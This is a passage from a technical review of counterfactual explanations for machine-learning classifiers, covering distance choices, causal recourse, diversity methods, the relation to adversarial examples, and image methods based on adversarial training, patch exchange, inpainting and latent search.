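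The diabetes experiment uses eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, from a database on women of Pima heritage. Wachter and colleagues trained a similar network to give a risk score between 0 and 1 and searched for inputs that would score 0.5. They used the MAD-weighted L1 distance and kept every variable within its range in the training data. Most results changed only a few variables. The third woman, for instance, would have had a score of 0.51 with a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and a serum insulin level of 160.5.

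### Treating variables as independent

All three distances add up the changes one variable at a time, which builds in the independence that Wachter and colleagues assumed. One of their reasons for assuming it was that people can use an explanation to look for errors in their records, and the L1 distance suits this purpose particularly well. If errors are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error of size $e_k$ is proportional to $\exp(-|e_k|/\mathrm{MAD}_k)$, their joint probability is proportional to $\exp(-d)$. The counterfactual with the smallest distance is therefore also the most probable set of errors that would explain the unwanted result.

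Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell accepted that a causal model, which describes how variables influence each other, might help experts, such as a doctor deciding which treatment would take a patient out of a risk group. They wanted to show how far one could get without such a model.

The assumption that features change independently is misleading when people treat the explanation as advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a bank that lends if salary plus five times savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. If the search treats salary and savings as independent, its explanation is that she needs to earn $25,000 more or save $5,000 more. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to her savings, which is enough to qualify, so the suggested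 raise is more than twice what she needs. Barocas and colleagues similarly point out that an employee who waits for a raise may need a smaller one, because her length of employment grows in the meantime.

Such advice can also fail completely. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who act on a counterfactual by planting rice at a higher altitude. The higher field is also colder, so the predicted yield may not improve. The researchers prove that acting on a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the intended result only if the variables it changes don't affect any others, which is rarely true of a classifier's input data.

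A causal model would solve this only if it were correct. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) notes that an incorrect model can recommend wasteful or useless steps, and that complete causal knowledge is generally unavailable. This supports the 2017 paper's caution, at least where the explanation is used to check a decision rather than plan a response.

### Choosing the target

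The squared penalty is zero only when the classifier's output equals $y'$, so the choice of $y'$ affects how far the search moves. For a classifier with two classes, a developer can set $y'$ to a probability of 1 for the other class, a lower probability such as 0.9, or 0.5, the decision boundary.

A target of 1 is the easiest to write down and probably the worst choice. Mothilal and colleagues point out that a counterfactual only has to pass the threshold, and that pulling it towards 1 produces larger changes than the decision requires. A network's probability also approaches 1 only as its score goes to infinity, so increasing $\lambda$ would push the input further and further from the original. They replace the squared penalty with a hinge loss, which for a target class coded as 1 is

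$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \operatorname{logit}(f(x'))\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero once the logit, or raw score, reaches 1 (a probability of about 0.73), and after that only the distance matters. In their loan data, other penalties had led the search to raise incomes to the maximum, and this one prevented that.

A counterfactual exactly on the decision boundary may change a photograph too slightly for people to recognise the difference. For example, a face with a 0.5 probability of smiling could have an ambiguous mouth. A face at 0.9 is likely to be easier to read, although it has changed more than was necessary to flip the classifier's decision.

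With more than two classes, the developer must also define what counts as reaching the target. A probability above 0.5 is sufficient but not necessary, because a class with a probability of 0.4 is still the predicted label if every other class has a lower probability. The weaker requirement is that the target score higher than every other class.

Later methods add more conditions to the objective. Verma and colleagues give a general form in which the search may alter only variables that a person can act on, one extra term penalises the number of changes, and another penalises distance from the training data. Each extra term needs its own weight. The multi-objective method of Dandl and colleagues, as *counterfactuals* (2023) describes it, avoids weights by keeping four objectives separate: reaching the target, staying close, changing few variables and resembling real data. It uses a genetic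 algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find solutions that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another, and the user then has to choose among them.

### One counterfactual or several

Wachter and colleagues suggested that the local minima from their random restarts could serve as a varied set of explanations. This works only if there are several minima. Russell shows that for a linear classifier the objective has just one, so every restart finds the same counterfactual. In the bank example, the search would find an income of 35 each time and never find that paying off half the debt would also work. Mothilal and colleagues also tried restarts with neural networks. On data about bail decisions, most of the ten counterfactuals they requested for each person were duplicates or failed to change the decision.

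Their own method, known as DiCE, searches for all $k$ counterfactuals together and rewards them for being different from each other. The reward is the determinant of a table whose entries are $1/(1 + d(c_i, c_j))$ for each pair of counterfactuals $c_i$ and $c_j$. For two counterfactuals at distance $d$ this comes to

$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+d)^2}$$

which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. On four data sets, nearly all of the results were distinct and changed the decision, even when the researchers asked for ten. They were also further from the original input than those of the simpler methods, because a varied set cannot consist entirely of nearest points. The approach remains a reference point, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) still defines diverse counterfactuals by it.

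Russell instead obtains varied counterfactuals by forbidding some of the changes made in each one and searching again. He repeated the law-school experiment with this method and a linear classifier. The first of the five students, who was white and had an above-average prediction, would have fallen below average with an LSAT score of 33.9 instead of 39.0, with a GPA of 2.5 instead of 3.1, or if the student had been black. The original search reported only a lower LSAT score for this student. Just 6% of the students in the data were black, so the distance heavily penalised a change of race. Russell notes that with a slightly less biased classifier, the original method might never have revealed the bias for any student.

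A longer list of counterfactuals may be no more informative than a short one. In Russell's credit data, the first few counterfactuals for each applicant changed few variables, but the last one for one applicant changed thirteen. Towards the end of a list, the same large changes tended to recur with minor variations, and he recommends shortening the list before showing it to a customer.

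## Why the same search on pixels produces adversarial examples

Wachter and colleagues minimised their objective over eight medical variables. The same objective can be applied unchanged to a photograph with more than a hundred thousand pixel values, but the search then tends to produce an adversarial example.

Wachter and colleagues had warned of this. They discussed DeepFool, an algorithm that attacks an image classifier by looking for the smallest change that alters the label, and called such a change "a counterfactual by a different name". They gave two reasons why these attacks don't explain anything. First, the standard attacks use unsuitable distances, which favour small changes to many variables over larger changes to a few. Second, the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that whether a solution comes from a "possible world" matters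 at least as much as how close it is to the starting point.

This problem delayed work on images for some time. Verma and colleagues found that most of the methods they reviewed had been tested only on tabular data or on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) attributed this to adversarial examples.

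### Why invisible changes cost so little

A hypothetical linear classifier shows how this happens. Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. A positive total means "smiling". The weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. The photograph of an unsmiling face scores −3.

An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255. Suppose the search shifts every value by one such step, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score then rises by

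$$\frac{1}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.01 \approx 5.9$$

which takes it from −3 to +2.9. The classifier now labels the face "smiling", and nobody could see the difference. A person who wanted to show a smile would instead repaint the mouth, for example by changing a patch of 40 by 40 pixels by 0.5 per value. The distances of the two changes are:

| Change | Euclidean distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
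| Every value by 1/255 | 1.5 | 590 |
| A 40 by 40 patch by 0.5 | 35 | 2,400 |

The image with the invisible change is much closer to the original than the one with the repainted mouth, under both distances. Repainting the mouth also might not change the label. If all 4,800 changes in the patch matched the signs of the weights, the score would rise by 24, but if they were unrelated to the signs, most would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.35. Someone painting a smile chooses colours that look like a smile, so the effect would probably be somewhere in between.

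The search produces adversarial examples on pixels because an image has so many inputs. When $d$ values each move by the same small amount in the right direction, the change in the score grows in proportion to $d$, but the Euclidean distance grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. A loan applicant has perhaps two numbers to adjust, so tiny adjustments barely change her score. In an image with 150,528 values, changing each by about half a brightness step is enough to reach the decision boundary, at a Euclidean distance of only 0.77.

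Minimising the L1 distance doesn't produce a smile either, although it kept the bank's explanation short. The search puts the change into the values with the largest weights. If sixty of the weights were 0.05, moving those sixty values from one end of the brightness range to the other would raise the score by 3, at an L1 distance of 60. The face would then have a few dozen oddly coloured dots.

Real networks are not linear, although a linear approximation often works well for steps this small. The arithmetic above shows that a classifier with many inputs can be this sensitive, but it doesn't explain why trained networks are. Researchers disagree about whether linearity is the cause. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews the main explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly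 linear behaviour of many models. Tanay and Griffin argued that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that adversarial examples lie just outside the real data, near tilted decision boundaries. Ilyas and colleagues attributed them to patterns in the training images that predict the label well but that people don't use.

### Whether the two are the same thing

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, because both come from finding the smallest change to the input that changes its label. They ask why a counterfactual explains a decision while an adversarial example is baffling, and reject both reasons Wachter and colleagues gave.

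Browne and Swift answer the point about distance by citing Su and colleagues, who found that changing a single pixel was enough in most cases to give an image at least one other label. A one-pixel change is visible and as sparse as a change can be, but it explains nothing. This seems to refute the idea that sparsity is enough. Browne and Swift answer the point about possible worlds by noting that adversarial images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera. This argument is weaker because it proves only that people can make such images, and Browne and Swift grant that such noise is unlikely to occur by chance. Wachter and colleagues probably needed a condition on how likely an image is, and "possible" was too strong a word for it.

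Browne and Swift attribute the difference to what the variables mean, because a loan applicant understands income but the redness of one pixel has no meaning to people. They would prefer counterfactuals about the network's internal features. For example, the network labelled a picture "building" because a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps had a value of 0.32, and it would have chosen "car" if the value had been 0.87. Such explanations require neurons with a recognisable meaning, and not every neuron has one. Browne and Swift cite a neuron that responds to various kinds of sports ball, but also another that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

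However, meaningful variables do not prevent attacks. Freiesleben imagines a loan applicant who gets her loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The number of pets is as easy to understand as income, but the false claim still tricks the bank. Pictures can also be understood without meaningful variables. A viewer has to recognise the change as a whole, such as a closed mouth becoming an open one, but doesn't need to read pixel values.

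Freiesleben argues that the concepts differ even though the search is the same. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits never made a mistake. The search could still start from a 3 and find the most similar image that the classifier labels 9, and this image would be a counterfactual. It would also really be a 9, so it couldn't be an adversarial example, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified. In Freiesleben's definitions, a counterfactual $c$ to the image $x$ solves

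$$\min_{c} \; d(c, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c) \neq f(x)$$

while an adversarial example $a$ must meet three conditions:

$$f(a) \neq f(x), \qquad d(a, x) < \epsilon, \qquad f(a) \neq \text{the true label of } a$$

A counterfactual therefore has to be as close as possible to the original image, whatever its true label. An adversarial example can lie anywhere within the distance $\epsilon$ that the attacker allows, but the classifier must mislabel it.

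The perfect classifier shows that "counterfactual" and "adversarial example" have different meanings, but for an actual photograph, the nearest image across the boundary usually satisfies both definitions. Freiesleben explains that this happens because most inputs close to a photograph are unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier is unreliable on such inputs. Requiring maximal closeness also means, awkwardly, that the noisy face in the invented example would be a proper counterfactual if it were the nearest image, while the face with a repainted smile would not. Freiesleben accepts that anyone who settles for a more distant image is either ignoring a better counterfactual or admitting that the distance measure is imperfect. With pixel distances, the measure is surely at fault.

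Misclassification is also a poor guide to whether an image explains anything. The smile classifier discussed earlier had come to rely on lipstick. If an edit removes the lipstick but keeps the smile, and the classifier labels the new picture "not smiling", the picture is misclassified. It is an adversarial example under Freiesleben's definition if it is close enough to the original. But a developer would learn more from it than from a correctly labelled picture of a closed mouth.

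Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, approached the question mathematically, by comparing the solutions of particular algorithms. Take a linear score $f(x) = w^{T}x + b$, a target score $s$ and the squared Euclidean distance. With $\lambda$ as the weight on reaching the target, as in the previous section, the objective of Wachter and colleagues gives the change

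$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2 + 1/\lambda}\, w$$

and DeepFool gives

$$\delta = \frac{-f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Both changes point in the same direction, along the weights $w$. If the target is the decision boundary, $s = 0$, they differ only by the term $1/\lambda$, which vanishes as $\lambda$ grows. The paper gives a finite $\lambda$ at which they match exactly, but its derivation appears to drop a factor. With the factor restored, they match exactly only in the limit. A well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner also moves the input along $w$, by an amount that depends on a constant the attacker chooses, so a suitable constant makes it match too. For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues derived upper limits on the distance between the solutions. For the Carlini and Wagner attack, the limit shrinks as the original score gets closer to the target.

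They tested these results on tables of income, bail and credit data, not on images. For neural networks trained on the income and bail data, they compared which variables each method changed most. The rank correlation between Wachter and colleagues' method and the two attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same order. This supports Browne and Swift's claim of formal equivalence. But counterfactual explanations are easiest to read on these kinds of data, so a method can produce nearly the same output as an attack and still be useful for explanation.

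Choosing a better distance would probably not solve the problem with images. Freiesleben points out that published adversarial examples look almost identical to the originals, so any distance that agrees with human judgement should also count them as close. A search for the closest image would still find them. The remaining options are to change the classifier or the set of images that the search may return.

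### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, change the classifier. They consider resistance to adversarial examples a necessary condition for counterfactuals computed directly on pixels. The usual way to achieve it is adversarial training, which solves

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Bigl[ \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} L\bigl(y, f(x')\bigr) \Bigr]$$

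$y$ is the correct label of the training image $x$, and $L$ is a penalty that grows as the classifier gives that label a lower probability. For each training image, the inner maximisation searches for the change within distance $\epsilon$ that increases $L$ the most. The outer minimisation adjusts the classifier so that it classifies the changed image correctly. Once small changes mostly stop affecting the classifier, a search has to change the image more to alter the label, and these larger changes tend to introduce features of the target class.

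The search itself also differs from the one in the 2017 paper. Instead of fixing the target and minimising the distance, Augustin and colleagues fix the distance and maximise the probability $P_t$ of the target class:

$$\max_{x'} \; P_t(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

This $\epsilon$ limits how much the search can change the picture, and Boreiko and colleagues find it easier to interpret than $\lambda$. But the search makes the classifier as confident as possible within that limit, so the result usually goes well beyond the smallest change that would have altered the label. On an ordinary network, the same search quickly reached very high confidence in the target class while adding only fine-grained noise.

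Adversarial training alone leaves a classifier too confident about images that belong to none of its classes. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second training term and called the combination RATIO. The added term trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on unrelated images, even after the small changes that most increase its error, as in adversarial training. Classifiers trained with RATIO typically became confident only when recognisable features of a class had appeared in the image.

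This resistance somewhat lowers accuracy on unchanged images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network labelled 96.2% of the test images correctly. When the researchers allowed each image to change by a Euclidean distance of 0.5, about two brightness steps per value, its accuracy fell to 0%. The better of two RATIO networks scored 93.5% on the unchanged images and 70.5% on the changed ones. On CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes, accuracy on unchanged images dropped from 81.5% to 74.4%.

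Boreiko and colleagues applied the approach to ImageNet and found that the choice of distance still mattered. They compared three members of the family

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_p = \Bigl( \sum_i |x_i - x'_i|^p \Bigr)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, the L1 distance, the search turned single pixels of a dung beetle photograph into extreme colours, much like the dots on the invented face. With $p = 2$, the Euclidean distance, it changed the background as well as the object. They proposed $p = 1.5$ as a compromise, which kept the changes mainly on the object.

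The usual attack algorithm has to bring the image back within the budget after each step, and there is no efficient way to do that when $p = 1.5$, so Boreiko and colleagues used a variant of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. At each step, it finds the permitted image that would be best if the classifier were linear, then moves the current image part of the way towards it. A mixture of two permitted images is also permitted, so the search stays within the budget.

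Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged the results for 94 images. They called 38.2% of the pictures made with $p = 1.5$ realistic, compared with 33.8% for the Euclidean distance and 23.5% for L1. They also found the changes made with $p = 1.5$ subtle but understandable more often than those made with the other two distances. They saw meaningful features of the target class about as often with $p = 1.5$ (63.1%) as with the Euclidean distance (64.0%). Even the best version looked unrealistic most of the time, although Boreiko and colleagues stress that they wanted to explain the classifier rather than produce attractive pictures.

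This remedy's main weakness is that it explains a different classifier. Someone already using an ordinary network would have to replace it with a resistant one, and the network that produced these ImageNet pictures classified only 57.5% of test images correctly. If they instead trained a resistant copy and explained that, the explanation would describe the copy, and the training might have removed the sensitivity they were looking for.

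Some findings from a resistant classifier do carry over to other networks. When Boreiko and colleagues generated counterfactuals for the class "Granny Smith", they found that their classifier associated this apple with watermarks because of a bias in the training photographs. Other ImageNet classifiers had the same fault. A shortcut that comes from the data is likely to affect any network trained on those data, so a resistant classifier can point a developer to a possible fault, which she still has to test for in her own network.

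### Requiring a realistic image

The alternative is to leave the classifier alone and enforce the condition from the opening section that the counterfactual must lie on the data manifold. A generator $G$ stands in for the manifold, and the search runs over its codes $z$ instead of pixels:

$$\min_{z} \; d\bigl(x, G(z)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\bigl(G(z)\bigr) = t$$

Some methods measure the distance between codes rather than images, and diffusion methods impose the condition less directly, through denoising.

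The invented classifier gives a rough idea of the constraint's effect. Without the constraint, the search can move in 150,528 independent directions and reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.77. Suppose that near the original photograph the generator can vary its output in only 512 independent directions, with no particular relation to the classifier's weights. The shortest distance to the boundary along those directions is then about $\sqrt{150{,}528/512} \approx 17$ times as large, or about 13. A change of this size can be visible, especially if concentrated around the mouth. In practice, a smile classifier's weights should be somewhat related to how mouths vary, so the distance would be shorter.

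Searching a generator's latent space can still produce adversarial examples, so a method that does this has to check for them. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, with an attack by Zhao and colleagues that searches the latent space of a GAN. They proved that the two methods solve the same problem if they share a generator and an encoder and every variable is free to change.

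A more basic objection is that the constraint hides the fact that noise does change the classifier's label. If a constrained search returns a smiling face, the viewer will conclude that the classifier responds to the mouth, without learning that it would also have responded to a change too faint to see. Augustin et al. and Boreiko et al. both avoided generators partly for this reason. They wanted the classifier alone to determine which changes appear.

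One could reasonably use the two searches for different purposes. A developer who only wants to know how her classifier treats ordinary photographs might ignore noise that no camera would record, while someone worried about attacks needs the unconstrained search. The findings of Ilyas and colleagues complicate this division. If adversarial examples exploit faint patterns that occur in real training images and predict their labels, those patterns may also influence how the classifier labels ordinary photographs. A generator that doesn't reproduce them would leave out part of what the classifier uses, and the counterfactual would lose fidelity even if it looked natural.

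A developer with gradient access can at least find out how serious this is for a given photograph by running the search with and without the constraint. She won't be able to name what changed in the unconstrained result, but she can measure its distance from the original to see how small a change is enough to alter the label.

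## Changing regions: patches from other images and generated infill

A search can also avoid invisible noise by taking its changes from a second photograph. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) replace a few regions of the factual image with regions from a "distractor", a photograph that the classifier already assigns to the target class. In one of their examples, the classifier labels a bird "crested auklet" and the target class is "red-faced cormorant". The explanation marks the beak in both photographs, which means that the classifier would be more likely to label the bird a cormorant if its beak looked like the cormorant's.

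### Exchanging cells between two photographs

The exchange takes place inside the classifier, not among the pixels. Goyal and colleagues cut the network in two. The first part, $\phi$, turns a photograph into a coarse grid of cells and describes each cell with a list of numbers, its features. The second part, $g$, computes the class probabilities from the grid. In VGG-16, the network they used for birds, the grid has 7 by 7 cells with 512 features each. With $x$ for the factual image and $\tilde{x}$ for the distractor, the altered grid is

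$$h = (1 - a) \odot \phi(x) + a \odot P\,\phi(\tilde{x})$$

Each grid is written here as a table with 49 rows, one per cell. The list $a$ has a 1 for every cell to replace and a 0 for every cell to keep, and $\odot$ multiplies each row by its entry in $a$. The matrix $P$ reorders the distractor's cells, so that a beak at the top left of the distractor can replace a beak at the bottom right of the other photograph.

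Suppose the auklet's beak is in cell 17 and the cormorant's is in cell 24. Then $a$ has a 1 in position 17 and zeros elsewhere, and row 17 of $P$ has its only 1 in column 24. Row 17 of $h$ now contains the 512 features of the cormorant's beak, while the other 48 rows still describe the auklet. The second part of the network computes the class probabilities from these combined features.

The aim is to change the label with as few exchanges as possible. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Goyal and colleagues search greedily. They test all 49 × 49 = 2,401 single exchanges, keep the one that gives the target class the highest probability, and repeat until the label changes. This search can miss a smaller set of exchanges that works only in combination. They also tried a relaxed version, in which $a$ and each row of $P$ may contain fractions that add up to one, so that gradient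 descent can adjust them. On bird images, the relaxed version found the same exchange as the exhaustive test in 80% of cases.

The bird photographs came from Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a collection of 200 species. Changing the label took 7.4 exchanges on average when the target species was random, and 5.3 when it was a similar species. The choice of distractor photograph mattered less than the choice of target species. The most important cell of the factual image was the same 78% of the time when searches used different photographs of the same target species, compared with 42% when they used different target species.

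The result is a grid of features, which can't be viewed as an image. To illustrate it, Goyal and colleagues paste the marked region into the factual image. This works well for handwritten digits, where one added stroke can make a convincing 4, but with birds the pasted piece often has the wrong size or angle. A developer therefore has no finished image to run through the classifier as a check. She also needs more than gradient access, because she has to overwrite features in the middle of the network.

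Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, call such explanations faithful by design because the original classifier computes the changed decision. This is true of the decision, but the claim is too strong for the marked region. By their own figures, each cell in VGG-16 depends on an area 212 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide, so the "beak" cell may also contain information about the rest of the cormorant. The mixed grid may also be one that no photograph would produce, in which case the second part of the network processes unfamiliar input, much as it does with adversarial noise.

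### Exchanging like for like

Goyal and colleagues' search is free to replace a wing with a head if that raises the target's probability most. Vandenhende and colleagues add a reward for exchanging matching parts. A second network, trained on photographs without labels, describes cell $i$ of the factual image by features $u_i$ and cell $j$ of the distractor by $\tilde{u}_j$. The match between them is

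$$L_{ij} = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot \tilde{u}_j / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(u_i \cdot \tilde{u}_k / \tau)}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the measure more selective. The search then picks the exchange with the highest value of $\log g_t(h) + \lambda \log L_{ij}$, where $g_t$ is the probability of the target class. The bird classifier's own features were a poor substitute for the second network's, probably because a classifier learns to separate one species' beak from another's.

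Vandenhende and colleagues also let the search draw on several distractors, since the useful part may be hidden in any one photograph. That multiplies the number of exchanges to test, so they first discard all but the 10% of pairs that match best. On CUB with VGG-16, they measured how often the two exchanged cells contained the same labelled body part:

| Search | Same part | Exchanges needed | Time (seconds) |
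|---|---|---|---|
| One distractor (Goyal and colleagues) | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| One distractor, matching parts | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| Several distractors | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| Several distractors, matching parts | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| The same, after discarding poor matches | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The full method gains 27 percentage points over the original. The true matching rate is probably higher than 35%, because the labels mark only the centre of a part and a wing can extend over two cells. The full method is ten times faster, as the paper claims, than a search through several distractors without the discarding step, but slightly slower than the original search with one distractor.

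With a single distractor, requiring exchanged parts to match raised the number of exchanges from 5.5 to 6.8. The requirement makes the exchanges easier for people to follow but reduces their effect on the classifier. Replacing a wing with a head looks like nonsense to a person, for example, but that exchange may have changed the classifier's output the most.

*Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) restricts the search further. A segmentation model separates the animal from the background in both photographs, and a heat map ranks the cells of the factual image by their importance to the classifier. The search tries only the top-ranked cells within the animal. The gains over Vandenhende and colleagues' method are small and inconsistent. On CUB, the share of matching parts rose from 35.3% to 36.5% with the VGG-16 network but fell from 30.2%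 to 29.1% with ResNet-50. The number of exchanges fell slightly with both networks, and on dog breeds with VGG-16 it fell from 6.6 to 5.9. The clearest benefit is speed, since ranking the cells cut the running time of one experiment from 65 to 32 minutes.

The evaluation behind these gains may favour Zhang and colleagues' method, because it counts the same body-part labels they used to prompt the segmentation model. Restricting the search to the animal also makes background shortcuts much harder to find. If a classifier recognised cormorants by the water behind them, the search would still cover only the bird.

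### Removing a region and filling the gap

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, by Chang and colleagues, introduces FIDO, a method that needs no distractor because it tests which regions the classifier can do without. A network can't process an image with missing regions, so they have to be filled. Earlier methods used grey, blur or random noise. FIDO uses an inpainter, a generator that fills a gap with content to suit its surroundings.

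Let the mask $m$ have a 1 for every pixel to keep and a 0 for every pixel to replace, and let $\hat{x}$ be the infill. The altered image is

$$x_m = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \hat{x}$$

FIDO has two objectives. The deletion objective looks for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the score of the original class $c$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \theta}\bigl[\, s_c(x_m) + \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 \bigr]$$

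The preservation objective looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the inpainter replaces everything else:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \theta}\bigl[ -s_c(x_m) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 \bigr]$$

(The paper prints the two penalties the other way round, which doesn't fit its definition of the mask.) The score $s_c$ is the log-odds of the class, $\log p_c - \log(1 - p_c)$, and $\theta$ holds each pixel's probability of being kept. The search draws random masks according to these probabilities, fills in the removed pixels, runs the classifier on the results and uses gradients to adjust $\theta$. This takes about a minute per photograph.

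FIDO returns $\theta$ itself, displayed as a saliency map. The map shows which pixels support the label "drake", but neither objective includes a target class, so it can't show what would have made the classifier output "goose". *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) does target a class, using the classifier to guide what a generator generates in a chosen region.

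Chang and colleagues found more artefacts with the deletion objective. They suspect that this is because an image can leave its class by moving towards any of ImageNet's 999 others, a freedom that adversarial examples also exploit. They therefore compared kinds of infill using the preservation objective, on 50,000 photographs. Lower is better in both columns:

| Infill | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
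|---|---|---|
| Mean colour (grey) | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| GAN inpainter | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The saliency metric is better when a map marks a small area that the classifier still recognises after cropping and enlargement. The localisation error is the share of photographs in which a box around the marked pixels fails to match the box that a person drew around the object. Of the infills, the GAN inpainter has the best saliency metric and the worst localisation error. I would give the localisation error little weight here, because a classifier may need only a bird's head to recognise the bird, and because a box placed in the centre of every photograph, without using the classifier, has an error of 46.9%.

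Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested the infill more directly. They cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the gaps and ran a classifier on the results. The classifier still gave the correct label for 26.4% of the images filled with blur and 13.3% of those filled with grey, because the birds' outlines remained visible. The figure was 8.9% with an inpainter and 4.4% with random noise, but a classifier may fail on a noisy image because of the noise rather than because the bird is gone. Grey has the same problem. When Agarwal and Nguyen greyed out random patches of 200 photographs, the classifier assigned about a fifth of the results to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a kind of mushroom.

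Agarwal and Nguyen also disagree with Chang and colleagues about the objective. Preservation requires the inpainter to generate a whole background from the object alone, which it was not trained to do, and it added feathers and beaks to the background. Their method uses deletion and had a localisation error of 24.0%, against 27.9% for FIDO in the same test. The same method with blur instead of inpainting reached 24.4%, so the inpainter accounts for little of that improvement.

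Inpainters have since improved. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) measured how far filled images depart from real ones. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's features for two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. A newer inpainter, LaMa, scored 6.7, a flat colour 30.5 and the inpainter family that Agarwal and Nguyen used 56.5, so by this measure the older inpainters were less realistic than a flat colour. But LaMa was good enough to rebuild some rose hips from a thin edge that the mask had left uncovered, and the classifier remained confident. Lindl and colleagues solved this by widening the mask by a few pixels. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model to fill gaps with content from the classifier's second-choice class. It fills no more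 than half the image because, with larger gaps, the model often just adds another object.

### Parts, colours and shapes

Replacing regions suits classes that differ in a few local parts, such as similar bird species, which differ in their beaks, crowns and wing markings. Goyal et al. and Vandenhende et al. both used their marked pairs to teach people to identify birds. Replacing regions can also help a developer understand a mistake. In one example from Goyal et al., the classifier mistook a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird. With the correct species as the target, the search copied in a red wing spot, which was hard to see in the original photograph.

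In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) developed a method specifically for such mistakes. They dampen the features around each cell in turn and record how far the prediction's score falls. The cell with the largest fall is the most likely cause of the mistake, so they replace it with a similar, influential cell from one of 20 correctly classified photographs. They repeat this until the classifier gives the right answer, or stop after 100 rounds.

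Colour and texture are harder to separate because each cell contains both. If a cell from an orange replaces a cell from an apple, the hue and the peel change together, and the new label doesn't show which change mattered. Vandenhende and colleagues tried to separate these properties with additional classifiers for attributes such as "striped wing". The attribute they named as most important was a real difference between the two bird species in 74.5% of cases, compared with 67.0% when they started from Goyal and colleagues' exchanges. These percentages don't show whether the classifier relied on that attribute.

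These methods handle overall shape worst, because no single cell contains a bird's posture or outline. In one failure that Goyal and colleagues report, the search replaced a bird's head with the distractor's long legs, perhaps as a step toward turning the body around. Inpainting can remove a body, but these methods don't use it to stretch or turn one. Changing a property of the whole picture, such as the lighting or a person's skin tone, would require exchanging nearly every cell, and the explanation would then amount to a different photograph.

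## Searching and training latent spaces: autoencoders, invertible networks and GANs

Exchanging cells between photographs cannot stretch a bird's body or turn a face. A generator can make such changes because changing one number in its latent code may affect every pixel of the image. Between 2018 and 2022, much of the research on realistic counterfactuals therefore edited latent codes instead of pixels or regions. Some methods searched the latent space of an already trained generator, and others trained a new generator for the classifier being explained. Diffusion models have since replaced these generators in much of the research, but newer methods use several of the same ideas.

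### Searching the latent space of a finished generator

A latent search has three steps. First, an encoder converts the factual image $x$ into a code. Second, an optimiser starts from this code and adjusts it to solve

$$\min_z \; L\bigl(f(G(z)),\, t\bigr) + \mu\, d\bigl(x, G(z)\bigr)$$

where $L$ is large when the classifier $f$ gives the target class $t$ a low probability, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the distance. Third, the generator $G$ decodes the final code into the counterfactual image. The weights of both networks stay fixed, so a developer can use one generator to explain many classifiers. She needs gradient access to each of them.

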